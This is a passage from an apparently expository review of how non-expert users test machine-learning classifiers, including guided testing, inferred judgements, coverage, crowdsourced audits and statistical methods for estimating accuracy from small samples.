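People found nearly twice as many failures with the confidence version as with the unguided one. All three guided versions were significantly better than the unguided one on every measure in the table. Kulesza and colleagues don't report how the guided versions compared with each other, so the confidence version's lead over the other two is less certain.

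Even with the confidence version, the average participant missed about 18 of the 30 wrong labels. People had only a rough idea of how well they had done. They felt most successful with the missing-words version, although they found the fewest wrong labels on average with it among the three guided versions. Participants rated helpfulness after trying all four versions and could see which ones had extra features, so some may have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for.

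### How well users judged

The researchers checked participants' marks against the messages' original discussion groups. The label matched the original group for 94% of firm approvals and 81% of "maybe right" marks. Rejections were less reliable, as the label was wrong for 77% of firm rejections but only 43% of "maybe wrong" marks.

In pilot interviews, people said they used "maybe wrong" as a reminder to come back to a message once they knew the topics better. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that a separate reminder mark could be useful. The 77% also covers only a small part of what participants rejected. In an average guided session, they made 2.4 firm rejections and 2.7 tentative ones, but corrected the topic directly 8.2 times. The researchers give no separate accuracy figure for those corrections.

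Wrong approvals are rarer in percentage terms, but there were many more approvals. Participants approved about 42 labels per guided session, and 8% of those conflicted with the original topic, or three or four per session. Participants found about 11 failures on average across the guided versions, so they read and accepted roughly one wrong label for every three they caught. A wrong approval also does more harm than a missed message, because the user has no reason to return to it and the assistant learns from it.

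Some of these disagreements may not be the participants' mistakes. A question about insurance could suit cars as well as motorcycles, regardless of which group its author posted it to. The messages were also from 1994, so younger participants may not have recognised the people and events they mentioned. People sorting their own mail would know the context and could decide for themselves what belongs in each category, but they could still misread a message or click the wrong mark.

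A program can also help people judge whether a label is correct. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) describes a method that shows people similar examples, chosen to be typical of their category. The method made non-experts better at detecting a model's errors without making them less confident in its correct labels. The 2011 program explained why a message was worth testing but didn't show such examples.

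### Where the gain came from

The unguided version let people mark and sort messages in the same way as the others, but it lacked both the priority marks and the inferred tests, which are judgements that the program copies to similar messages. Without inferred tests, people could not see coverage grow as quickly. The grey marks may also have shown guided users which messages they could skip, and the coverage bar may have encouraged them to keep going. The trial therefore shows that the features helped as a package, but not how much of the gain came from the ordering. Comparison with a version that had randomly assigned priorities and all the other features would have shown the effect of the ordering alone.

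A rough calculation suggests that the guided ordering led participants to more wrong labels than chance would have, but to far fewer than a perfect ordering would have. Participants judged about 55 of the 200 messages per session. A random 55 would have included about eight of the 30 wrong labels, and a perfect ordering would have put all 30 among the first 55. In the guided versions, participants found about 11 failures and wrongly approved another three or four labels, so they must have seen about 14 wrong labels.

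In the unguided version, people found 6.5 failures, slightly fewer than a random selection would have contained. They presumably approved some wrong labels in this version too, so the result doesn't prove that they chose messages worse than chance. It fits the simulation, in which testing typical messages usually did no better than random choice.

The simulation also correctly predicted the order of the three guided versions, with confidence first and missing words last. But Groce and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between methods were much smaller with people. In the simulation, the best methods found at least three times as many failures as random choice. Real participants judged more than twice as many messages as the simulated user ever did, could ignore the suggestions, and sometimes approved a wrong label after reading the message.

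Participants who ran more tests with the guided versions found more failures, and the number of tests accounted for about a quarter of the variation in failures found between participants. The researchers found no clear relationship in the unguided version. This contrast doesn't establish that guidance made extra tests more useful, because they don't report testing whether the two relationships differed.

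All but eight participants were students, and they were judging strangers' messages. People testing a classifier they use every day might be more careful because the errors affect them, or might give up sooner because nobody is waiting for the results. The trial can't show which is more likely.

### Sharing the work with other users

Several people can share one classifier, as when colleagues use the same spam filter. A second 2011 study, *Mini-Crowdsourcing End-User Assessment of Intelligent Assistants* by Shinsel, Kulesza and colleagues, examined whether seeing other people's tests helps. The 48 participants were students with little or no programming experience. Each used the confidence version in four ten-minute sessions, which showed the marks of no one else, one other person, six others and eleven others. Each message set had 194 to 199 messages, and the classifier was 85% to 88% accurate.

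The other people's marks came from participants in an earlier trial, who had tested the same messages alone. The researchers left out one of the original twelve, who had done almost three times as well as the rest and whose marks would have left the new participants little to find. Where the earlier participants disagreed about a message, the screen showed both a tick and a cross, with the more popular one larger.

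| Others' marks shown | Errors found in total | Found by the others | Found by the participant | Errors the others approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | – | 11.1 | – |
| 1 person | 17.0 | 9.8 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| 6 people | 21.8 | 19.6 | 10.7 | 8.2 |
| 11 people | 24.1 | 22.5 | 12.1 | 6.9 |

The total counts each error once, even if several people found it, and includes errors that the program identified through inferred tests. People working alone found 12.7 errors, close to the 12.2 in the first study, so that result held up with new participants. But the second study had no unguided version, so it could not repeat the most important comparison, between guided and unguided testing.

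The total number of errors rose almost entirely because of the other people's work. Participants found 10 to 12 errors themselves in every condition, but with six or more others, most of these duplicated errors the others had found. Each participant added an average of 7.2 errors to what one other person had found, 2.2 to what six had found and 1.6 to what eleven had found. Total testing time rose much faster than the number of errors found. One person working alone found an error about every 47 seconds, while twelve people spent a combined two hours finding 24 errors, or about five minutes per error.

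Adding people did not always reduce mistakes, either. A group of six approved 8.2 wrong labels, more than one person or a group of eleven. Shinsel and colleagues think this is because six people cover many more messages than one person but seldom judge the same ones, so a wrong approval often goes unchallenged. With eleven people, enough judge each message for a majority to overrule some mistakes. The share of the others' judgements that agreed with the original topics rose from 88% with one person to 94% with eleven.

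Shinsel and colleagues also argue that participants did not trust the group blindly. The better evidence for this is the questionnaire, which asked whether the group's judgements were correct. In response, 24 people gave a qualified yes, ten a plain yes and four a no. Shinsel and colleagues base their argument on the share of participants' tests that checked messages the group had already judged, which rose from 49% with one other person to 87% with eleven. This is weaker evidence because the eleven had already judged 80% of the messages, so a participant choosing at random would have repeated their work most of the time.

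People reported less frustration when they could see the marks of six or eleven others (5.4 and 5.3 out of 21) than when they worked alone (7.4). These two comparisons were statistically significant, but the overall test across all four conditions was not, so the effect may not be real.

The second study also provides the best evidence that the ordering itself matters. Everyone had the priority marks, inferred tests and coverage bar, but people could choose whether to sort the list by priority. Those who did spent a median of just under five minutes with the list sorted that way. Groups of participants who used this order for longer than the median found about as many errors as the next larger groups of other participants. This advantage had mostly disappeared once the groups of other participants reached six people. Because sorting was optional, those who used it more may have found more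 errors simply because they were more diligent.

Clicking the priority column is therefore a low-effort alternative for a user with nobody to share the work. It is also the only option when the categories are personal, because other people can't judge those labels. Shinsel and colleagues point out that even people who share a spam filter may want it to block very different things.

Unlike sorting by confidence, using a larger group uncovered more of the wrong labels that the assistant had given with at least 80% confidence. The priority marks direct people away from those labels.

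### Similar help in later trials

Marking the least certain outputs does not always help. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, asked 36 German speakers to correct automatic speech transcripts. Each person used an interface with no marking, one that underlined about 4% of the words as doubtful, and one that underlined 13% to 21%. Their corrections reduced the error rate by similar amounts (47%, 48% and 45% respectively).

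The underlining affected where people looked. With the sparser version, they were more likely to change an error if it was underlined. But the confidence scores were a poor guide to errors. In the researchers' tests of nine speech recognition systems, only about half of the words marked as doubtful were wrong, and about half of the errors were not marked. Of the 16 people who commented on the feature, ten called it irritating and seven said they came to ignore it.

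The task was also different. Participants had to follow the whole transcript as the recording played, without replaying it, so the marks could not save them any reading. In the 2011 trials, people had time for only about a quarter of the messages, so a suggestion about which ones to read could make a real difference. Guided testing is probably most useful when people have more to check than they have time for.

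Suggestions can also help people who invent their own tests. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people look for failures in a shopping chatbot, with and without AI assistance. The assistance proposed things to try, pointed out possible failures in the replies and drafted reports. It more than tripled the share of attempts that exposed a failure. As in the 2011 trial, the different kinds of help were tested together, so the result doesn't show which was responsible.

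Participants also often accepted the AI's assessments and drafts with little change. That would be a serious problem for a personal classifier, where the user's own judgement is the only standard for a correct label. If a mail program suggested both which message to test and whether its label was wrong, its labels could end up being checked mostly against its own suggestions. The 2011 program avoided this for messages it prioritised, because it gave users a reason to check them but let users decide whether the labels were right.

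### Whether people would test unprompted

All these participants tested because researchers had asked them to, and Kulesza and colleagues left open whether people would do it on their own. They aimed their program at people willing to make a modest effort because the assistant's work mattered to them, such as a researcher who uses an assistant to categorise interview transcripts and whose findings would be invalid if it made too many mistakes. Based on Alan Blackwell's attention investment model, they expected people to test when the benefits seem greater than the effort. On that view, the high helpfulness ratings are encouraging because they suggest that people can see the benefit of testing once they have tried it.

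Recent surveys about chatbots differ on how often people check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked at least some of the time. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites much lower figures from other surveys, including one by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content.

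The difference may come largely from the questions, since someone who checks one answer in twenty can truthfully say they check sometimes. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) supports this reading. Its respondents reported a moderate amount of double-checking, but the survey found no consistent or systematic checking. High stakes prompted 38.9% of them to double-check, which fits the idea that people weigh the benefit against the effort.

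These are people's own accounts of what they do, and Kelley and colleagues note that little research exists on how people check AI output in everyday settings. People are also more easily prompted to check an answer than to test a classifier. A chatbot's answer is on the screen when they need it, and a surprising claim may lead them to use a search engine. A spam filter moves a message out of sight, so its user may never see the label that needs checking. To test the filter, the user has to set aside time and look at labels that seem fine.

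*WeAudit* (2025) followed participants after the supervised part of its study ended. In class, 45 university students spent 40 minutes looking for harmful patterns in an image generator's output and filed 164 reports. They then had three weeks to continue on an optional discussion forum, where 17 posted comments. Some preferred discussion to testing. One student, who wrote eight comments but only one report, said the discussion was more enjoyable and taught them more.

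Four months later, 17 of the original 45 students answered a follow-up survey, and about half of them (eight or nine people) said they had since looked for bias or harm from AI systems in their daily lives. The students who replied were probably more interested than those who didn't, and looking out for a problem takes less effort than working through a list of messages.

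## Extending one judgement to similar inputs

A participant who judged 55 of the 200 messages left 145 unjudged. To make each judgement cover more messages, the 2011 program copied it to similar ones. These copies, called inferred tests, count towards coverage, the share of labels marked by either the user or the program. Copying makes sense because classifiers usually treat similar inputs alike. If the assistant has correctly filed one message about changing a motorcycle's oil, it has probably filed the next one correctly for the same reasons.

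### The copying rule

Each time the user judges a message, the program does the following:

1. It finds all the untested messages to which the classifier gave the same label.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between each of them and the judged message. This is 1 minus the cosine distance, so 0 means that two messages have no words in common.
3. It copies the judgement to every message with a similarity above 0.05, as a grey tick or cross.
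4. It updates the coverage bar.

The user can overrule any grey mark, and most participants began by checking them. The classifier learns only from the user's own approvals, so a wrongly copied mark does not become training data.

Groce and colleagues illustrate coverage with ten inputs. Nine are very similar and have label A, while the tenth is unlike the rest and has label B. If the user approves any of the nine, the program copies the approval to the other eight, and coverage is 90%. Judging only the tenth gives 10% coverage because no other input is similar to it. Full coverage takes two tests here, one from each group.

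The same-label condition matters when the classifier gives similar inputs different labels. Suppose it labels eight of the nine inputs A and the ninth B, and the user rejects B. The rejection is no reason to doubt label A for the other eight, so the program leaves them unmarked.

Real messages don't form such tidy groups. One message may resemble two others that don't resemble each other. Judging the first would cover all three, but judging either of the others would cover only two.

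The threshold of 0.05 is low, although Groce and colleagues chose it in pilot tests and describe messages above it as very similar. If two messages each contain 50 different words once, they need only three words in common to reach 0.06. Almost any two English messages share "the", "and" and "is", so the threshold can separate messages only if the program ignores such words or gives them little weight.

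### How many messages the copies reached

In an average guided session, the participant judged about 55 messages and the program copied those judgements to another 62, covering 117 of the 200 messages in total. Two participants covered all 200 within their ten minutes.

Kulesza and colleagues then applied the participants' judgements to a larger collection of 1,448 messages from the same newsgroups and dates. The program copied the judgements to 568 more messages, so they covered 623 in total. Each judgement covered about 11 messages, including the one the participant had read, compared with about two in the original sessions.

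Most of that improvement comes from the size of the collection. The copies reached 43% of the unjudged messages in the small collection and 41% in the large one. Someone with 10,000 messages could expect even more copies per judgement, but more than half of the mailbox would probably still receive none. Kulesza and colleagues give accuracy figures only for the 200-message sessions, so it is unclear how many of the 568 copies were right.

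### How often the copies were right

Copied approvals agreed with the message's original topic 92% of the time, the same rate as the participants' own approvals. Copied rejections agreed only 19% of the time. But the assistant was right about 85% of the time, so random approvals would be right equally often, and random rejections would be right about 15% of the time.

Even these base rates are an imperfect comparison, because the copies did not reach a random sample of messages. Guided participants had read about 14 of the 30 wrong labels, which left about 16 among the 145 messages they had not judged. The 62 messages that the copies reached had an even lower error rate. About 4.4 of the 54.9 copied approvals were wrong and about 1.3 of the 6.9 copied rejections were right, so fewer than six of the 62 labels were wrong.

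| Source of the marks | Approvals right | Rejections right |
|---|---|---|
| The program's copies | 92% | 19% |
| Random marks on all 200 messages | 85% | 15% |
| Random marks on the 145 unjudged messages | 89% | 11% |
| Random marks on the 62 messages the copies reached | 91% | 9% |

The bottom two rows are rough estimates, since they combine averages and ignore the small rise in accuracy as the assistant learned from approved labels. If they are about right, the copied approvals were accurate mainly because the messages were easy to classify. Approving all 62 without considering the participant's judgements of neighbouring messages would have worked almost as well. The copied rejections were right about twice as often as random rejections among the same messages, so they carried some information, but four out of five were false alarms.

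The false alarms add little work. Groce and colleagues calculated that a participant who checked every copied rejection would read about five extra messages per session. In the second trial, by Shinsel and colleagues, the program's copied judgements identified about three errors per session for people working alone, about half of which the participant had not found.

Wrong approvals are more worrying. Four or five of the 30 wrong labels had a copied approval, so a user who skipped messages with copied approvals when looking for failures would miss about one failure in seven. Groce and colleagues nevertheless conclude that participants could safely skip these messages.

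### Why failures are harder to extend

Copied approvals are more likely to be correct than copied rejections because most labels are right anyway. Copying judgements only to messages with the same label makes copied rejections even less reliable. Suppose the assistant labels a message about towing a motorcycle "cars", and the user rejects the label. The program then finds similar messages labelled "cars", many of them about towing and trailers, and puts crosses on them, even though most really are about cars. When the user approves an ordinary message about cars, the same search also mostly finds messages about cars, so most of the copied approvals are correct.

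Participants' unreliable "maybe wrong" marks may also have contributed to the problem. But copies of firm rejections were no more accurate than copies of tentative ones, so Groce and colleagues conclude that the "maybe wrong" marks cannot fully explain it.

Similar messages sometimes fail for the same reason. To check this, Groce and colleagues added failed messages to the training set with their correct labels and trained new classifiers. Messages similar to the failures were about twice as likely as randomly chosen ones to change from a wrong label to the right one. They were also more likely to change label at all, and less likely to change to a wrong one.

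Labels near a known failure can be twice as likely to be wrong as labels overall and still be mostly right. If 10% of labels are wrong overall and 20% are wrong near a failure, a user who rejects the failed label and copies that rejection to similar inputs will be mistaken about four out of five of them.

Kulesza and colleagues suggest using a different similarity threshold for rejections. It would have to be higher, so that the program copied a rejection only to messages that were nearly the same. After a rejection, a program could also suggest similar messages for the user to test, without marking them itself.

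### What coverage leaves out

Full coverage means every label has a mark, but some marks may be crosses and some ticks may be wrong. In an average guided session, coverage was about 60%, and the participant or the program ticked about eight wrong labels.

Coverage is an imperfect guide in ordinary software testing too. Kulesza and colleagues cite research in other areas in which tests with higher coverage generally found more errors. But Groce and colleagues point out that one popular measure, the number of a program's branches that the tests have run, correlates only weakly with finding faults.

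Raising a classifier's test coverage can conflict with finding its failures. Shinsel and colleagues report that participants who favoured high-priority messages covered less of the collection than others did, probably because these messages were very unlike the training data and so had few neighbours to which a judgement could be copied. Yet these participants found more errors than the others when they had little or no help. Someone trying to fill the coverage bar quickly would instead judge typical messages, which have many neighbours but are seldom misclassified.

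Several people working together can achieve both aims. In the second trial, people working alone covered 51% of the messages on average. Those who could see the marks of eleven others covered 89%, leaving about 22 messages untested. In the larger groups, people who sorted by priority covered about as much as those who did not. Shinsel and colleagues suggest that a group is likely to include people with different strategies. One person could do something similar by starting with the high-priority messages and then judging one message from each large group of similar messages that still has no marks.

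### Noticing when earlier tests no longer apply

Coverage can also show when a user should test again. Kulesza and colleagues imagine a user who found the assistant reliable in the past and wants to know whether it still is. Whenever the user judges a message or a new one arrives, the program recalculates the labels, test priorities, copied marks and coverage, but it doesn't change labels the user has explicitly approved.

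Coverage falls when new messages are unlike any that the user has tested. Suppose a mailbox of 200 messages has full coverage and 50 more arrive. If only ten of the new messages are similar enough to receive a copied mark, coverage drops to 210 out of 250, or 84%, and the user can see which 40 messages need attention.

It can also fall when the classifier relabels old messages. If a message moves from "cars" to "motorcycles", it loses its grey tick because its label no longer matches that of the car message the user approved.

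Some changes would not lower coverage. For example, a new spam message might closely imitate a delivery notice that the user has approved as "not spam". If the filter lets the spam through, the program will find the notice, which is similar and has the same label, and copy its approval to the spam.

Neither trial tested this kind of monitoring. Participants made an initial assessment in short sessions, so there is no evidence yet on whether a falling coverage bar would prompt people to test again.

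### Letting the user decide what is similar

*Kaleidoscope* (Suresh, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) lets the user decide which messages should receive the same judgement, instead of relying on a count of shared words, which is a crude guide. The user starts with an example, such as a comment telling immigrants to leave. The tool finds comments with similar meanings by comparing vectors from a trained model, groups them, and lets the user add single comments or whole groups to a set. The user then specifies what the classifier should do with the set, such as flag every comment in it, and runs the test.

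One decision therefore applies to many comments, as in the 2011 program, but the user can look through them first. Thirteen Reddit users and moderators tried the tool on two content-moderation models, and their idea of what belonged in a set often changed as they searched. Some broadened it after finding new kinds of example, and others made it more precise or split it in two. A fixed threshold would not have allowed these changes, but building a set takes more effort than clicking a tick.

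### Predicting the user's own labels

A program can also learn to predict which label the user would choose for each input, then look for inputs where the classifier gives a different label. This is most useful when people disagree about the right answer. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) surveyed 17,280 people and found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and those who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Tuning a general classifier to individuals improved its accuracy by 86% on average.

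*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea in IndieLabel, a tool for checking Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), the user first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale. The comments cover the whole range of toxicity, with extra examples near the line between toxic and non-toxic.

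The tool then takes about 30 seconds to train a model of the user's opinions by collaborative filtering, which shops and film services use to recommend things that people with similar tastes liked. IndieLabel compares the user with the people who rated the classifier's training data. If the user's ratings resemble those of certain raters, the model gives those raters' opinions more weight when predicting how the user would rate unseen comments. Lam, Pan and colleagues report in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* that the model makes thousands of these predictions.

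The user picks a topic, and a chart shows where the classifier agrees or disagrees with the predicted opinions. The user can then read the comments, select examples and write a report for the developers. Covering several topics takes about half an hour.

Seventeen people without technical training tried IndieLabel. They found problems that formal audits had already identified and some that had received less attention. For example, the classifier missed veiled forms of hate and flagged slurs that marginalised groups had reclaimed. Participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when it was used as an insult, while others thought it was never acceptable in their community.

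Unlike the copying rule, this method can find a likely failure among inputs where the user has not yet rejected anything. But a disagreement between the model and the classifier may mean that the model has wrongly predicted the user's judgement. Suppose there are two labels, the classifier and the model are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 255 of every 1,000 comments, and the classifier will be wrong in only half of those. If the model is instead right 95% of the time, they will disagree on about 185, and the classifier will be wrong in about 77% of those.

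The model's accuracy therefore matters a lot. Stanford HAI reports that the team found 20 ratings sufficient but gives no accuracy figure. The classifier and the model learn from the same training data, so they may make some of the same mistakes. The chart would not show these as disagreements. IndieLabel also needs ratings from other people, which do not exist for one person's private mail folders.

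### Language models that imitate the user

A language model can predict a person's judgements from examples in its prompt, so it may not need other people's ratings. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) compared this approach with collaborative filtering and a method based on text vectors. The data included 20 rated sentences from each person, about as many as a user rates in IndieLabel.

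*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) argues that a model needs more than a person's final choices, and also uses records of how the person worked on screen and their later explanations of how they reasoned. Its 32 trained annotators made 4,200 judgements, about 130 each. Few users would judge that many messages, but a short explanation could make each judgement more useful. If someone rejects a label and writes "I file all insurance under cars", a language model could apply that to insurance messages with very different wording, whereas the 2011 program could copy the rejection only to messages that shared enough words.

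These models are classifiers too, and only the user can check their predictions. *AURA* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which a language model compares answers from other models and people can verify only some of its verdicts. The method uses learned vectors to compare uncertain cases with anchor cases. In one test with GPT-5.4 as the judge, it was more accurate with about 101 human-verified examples than baselines were with 590. At the pace of the 2011 participants, 101 judgements would take just under 20 minutes, although checking a model's answer to a coding question probably takes longer than checking the topic of a message.

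In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), a language model labels every item, and a program selects which labels a person should verify. The person's answer replaces the model's label for that item only, and the method does not guess what the person would say about the others. Its guarantee on errors holds even if the model's confidence is not calibrated. The paper tests the method on tasks such as labelling news articles as left, centre or right, where a person's rejection of one label would be a poor reason to reject the same label on a similar article.

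## What a few test results say about reliability

A user who judges 20 labels and rejects 12 of them has learned where a classifier fails, but not how often. Most of the methods described so far help users find where it fails, and they deliberately use unrepresentative tests. Random tests are a better guide to how often it fails.

### Estimating accuracy from random tests

Suppose the owner of the 200-message mailbox checks the labels on 20 randomly drawn messages and finds three wrong. The estimated accuracy is 17/20, or 85%, which happens to match the true accuracy, since 30 of the 200 labels are wrong. A different draw could easily have given a worse estimate. About one draw in six contains at most one wrong label, and about one in six contains at least five.

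A confidence interval shows how far off the estimate might be. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with the classifier's confidence. It is a range calculated from the test results, and a method for 95% intervals should produce ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. One good method for small samples is the Wilson interval. If a share p of n tests pass, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

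where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 17 passes in 20 tests, the interval runs from about 64% to 95%. The mailbox could therefore contain anywhere from about 10 to 72 wrong labels.

For 17 passes in 20 tests, the more familiar textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), would run from 69% to 101%. If all 20 tests passed, it would shrink to a single point at 100%, even though 20 tests can't prove a classifier perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small test sets and found that such intervals miss the true value too often. Even with 100 tests, the 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both of which give 64% to 95% for 17 passes in 20.

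Both calculations assume the mailbox is endless. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) gives the correction for drawing n inputs from a collection of N without repeats, which multiplies the variance of the estimate by (N − n)/(N − 1). For 20 messages out of 200, this reduces the typical error by only about 5%. The estimate describes only these 200 messages, so it applies to next month's mail only if that mail is similar.

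### Correcting for the choice of tests

Now suppose the owner judges the 20 messages with the lowest confidence and finds 12 failures. Treated as a random sample, these messages would suggest an accuracy of 40%, with a Wilson interval of 22% to 61%. That interval excludes the true figure of 85% because it accounts only for chance in random sampling, and the owner chose these messages for their low confidence. The other 180 messages contain only 18 wrong labels, so the assistant is right about 90% of them.

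To correct the estimate, the owner can draw another 20 messages at random from the remaining 180. If two of these fail, the failure rate among the 180 is about 10%, which suggests 18 wrong labels. Adding the 12 already found gives 30 in total, for an accuracy of 85%. The Wilson interval for two failures in 20 is 3% to 30%, so the 180 messages could contain between about 5 and 54 wrong labels. That puts the accuracy for the whole mailbox between 67% and 92%.

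The same calculation can be written as a weighting rule in which each tested message counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection. The owner was certain to judge the 20 lowest-confidence messages, so each counts once. Each of the other tested messages had a 20 in 180 chance of selection, or one in nine, so each counts nine times. The estimate is 12 × 1 + 2 × 9 = 30. No weight can represent a message that had no chance of selection, so no formula can recover the overall accuracy from the lowest-confidence messages alone.

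However, this split is slightly worse than 40 random tests for someone who only wants the accuracy. The table compares three ways to use 40 tests in this mailbox. The typical error is the standard deviation of the estimated number of wrong labels.

| How the owner uses 40 tests | Failures expected | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 at random from all 200 | 6 | 10.1 labels |
| 6 at random from the 20 least certain, 34 from the rest | 7 | 9.0 labels |
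| All 20 of the least certain, 20 from the rest | 14 | 11.4 labels |

The middle row follows a rule by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which gives each group a number of tests proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its results. For a group with failure rate p, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The larger group gets most of the tests because it accounts for most of the uncertainty. The allocation in the last row finds twice as many failures as the one in the middle row, and its estimate is only a little less precise.

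### Active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, developed a more general version of this method. Instead of dividing inputs into groups, a program gives every input its own chance of selection, with higher chances for inputs it expects the classifier to get wrong. It draws one input at a time and weights each result to correct for the unequal chances. For the mth of M tests from a collection of N, the weight is

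v = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

where q is the chance with which the program picked that input. If all remaining inputs are equally likely, every weight is 1 and the estimate is a plain average. In a series of 20 tests on the mailbox, a first message picked at four times the equal chance would have a weight of about 0.32, and one picked at half the equal chance would have a weight of 1.9.

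In theory, picking inputs in proportion to their actual errors would give a perfect estimate, but that would require knowing the answers in advance. Kossen and colleagues instead pick inputs using a second model, called a surrogate, trained to predict where the first one is wrong. On two collections of small photos, this method needed about a quarter as many labels as random testing to estimate the classifier's average loss, a score that penalises confident errors heavily, with equal precision. On a harder collection with 100 categories, it needed about half as many. The savings were similar for estimating accuracy on one of the easier collections.

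They advise against using the classifier's own uncertainty in place of a surrogate unless there is good reason to trust it. In one experiment with clothing photos, this worked worse than random testing. Confident errors are the main danger, because the program seldom picks them and gives them a very large weight when it does. If the first of 20 tests is a confident error that was a tenth as likely to be picked as under random testing, its weight is about 9, and it adds 46 percentage points to the estimated error rate.

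Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) saw such jumps in *DeepSample*, which compared eight ways to choose tests meant to both expose failures and estimate accuracy. In 200 tests on handwritten digits, random choice exposed about 15 failures. Random choice weighted toward low-confidence inputs exposed about 70, and its accuracy estimates were generally about as good as those from unweighted choice. A method that first picked a group by confidence and then an input within it exposed just as many, but its estimates sometimes jumped when the sample included a confident error. The researchers' own 2021 method exposed the most failures on the digits, about 80, but was among the worst at estimating accuracy.

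More recent studies report smaller savings than the original fourfold one, and some failures:

- Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used a language model as the surrogate to test other language models on text classification. The error of the estimate was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random tests.
- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, went back to groups. They had a smaller model answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers varied, and drew random tests from each group. This saved 15% to 28% of the labels. For a collection of 198 science questions, close to the size of the mailbox, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 random ones.
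- Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, found that random tests beat the 2021 method on two image collections, probably because the surrogate was a poor guide to errors. Their own method, which also uses a second program's predictions for the whole collection, generally did better than both.

The idea behind this last method also works with random tests. Suppose a second program disagrees with 40 of the assistant's 200 labels, or 20%. In 20 random tests, the program disagrees with five labels (25%) and the owner rejects four (20%). Because the sample contains a larger share of disputed labels than the whole mailbox, the owner can lower the estimated error rate by the difference of five percentage points, from 20% to 15%. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also provide confidence intervals, but the theory behind them assumes a large number of tests.

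A person with time for 40 tests would therefore gain little precision from these methods. The reduction Liu and colleagues report would amount to roughly 6 to 11 tests. Random tests give an unbiased estimate without a surrogate, and a mail program could select them at the press of a button.

### Which kinds of input are reliable

The owner can't tell from an overall accuracy of 85% which folders to trust. The owner could test each folder separately, but a few tests support only weak conclusions. If n random tests all pass, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This limit is about 14% after 20 passes and about 45% after five.

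If the owner spreads 20 tests evenly over the four folders and all of them pass, the result is fairly reassuring about the mailbox as a whole, but almost half the labels in any one folder could still be wrong. Five tests are enough to detect a very high error rate, since they would all pass less than 1% of the time if 30 of the 50 messages in a folder were wrong. If 15 were wrong, however, all five would pass about 15% of the time. A folder's accuracy is also uncertain after a single failure, as the Wilson interval for four passes in five runs from 38% to 96%. If the owner calculates a separate upper limit on the error rate for each folder, there is up to a 19% chance that at least one of the four limits is too low.

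Ghamizi and colleagues point out that errors in a machine-learned model are tolerable as long as their share stays within a set limit. The user can therefore choose a limit for each folder and work out how many tests are needed to show that the folder meets it. Showing that at most 20% of labels are wrong takes 14 passes in a row, 10% takes 29 and 5% takes 59. With 40 tests, it makes more sense to check the one or two folders where errors matter most than to spread the tests over many.

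To conclude more from the same tests, the user has to assume that the classifier handles some inputs similarly. If it is equally reliable in all four folders, the 20 passes apply to each folder and the limit is 14% everywhere. This is a strong assumption, because classifiers often confuse particular topics. The user can judge the car folder as a whole from random tests of it without such an assumption, but needs one to apply the result to messages about car insurance. The assumption is safer when the group is narrower and its messages are more alike.

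Ghamizi and colleagues argue that an error usually has many close neighbours with the same defect, but those neighbours are nearly identical inputs. The many false alarms among copied rejections show that messages with a few words in common don't necessarily share a defect. An easy way to check a group is to test the message in it that looks least like those already judged. A failure suggests that the group is too broad, while a pass gives some support for treating its messages alike.

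### Patterns noticed afterwards

Small samples also make groups look more different than they are. Suppose the assistant mislabels exactly 15% of the messages in every folder, and the owner tests five from each. There is about a 50% chance that at least one folder will have two or more failures, an observed error rate of at least 40%. The owner might then wrongly conclude that the assistant handles that folder worse than the others.

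The risk is greater when the user invents the groups after seeing the failures. Suppose the owner finds three failures in 20 random tests and looks for something they have in common, such as the sender, the length, the time of day or any of hundreds of words. If a feature occurs in a quarter of all messages and has nothing to do with errors, the chance that all three failures share it is 1 in 64. But if the owner checks 50 independent features of this kind, the chance that at least one fits all three failures is about 54%.

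A pattern found this way may be real, but the owner can't confirm it with the same failures that suggested it. If the assistant got three of the four tested insurance messages wrong, the owner should not conclude that it gets 75% of all insurance messages wrong. The owner should draw new insurance messages at random and calculate the failure rate from those alone.

### Mistakes by the judge

All these calculations assume that the user judges every label correctly. For personal categories, a mistake is a judgement that the user would reverse after a more careful reading. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, analyse the effect of such mistakes for AI judges, but the arithmetic is the same for people. If the true accuracy is θ and the judge accepts a share a of the right labels and rejects a share r of the wrong ones, the expected share of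 accepted labels is

aθ + (1 − r)(1 − θ).

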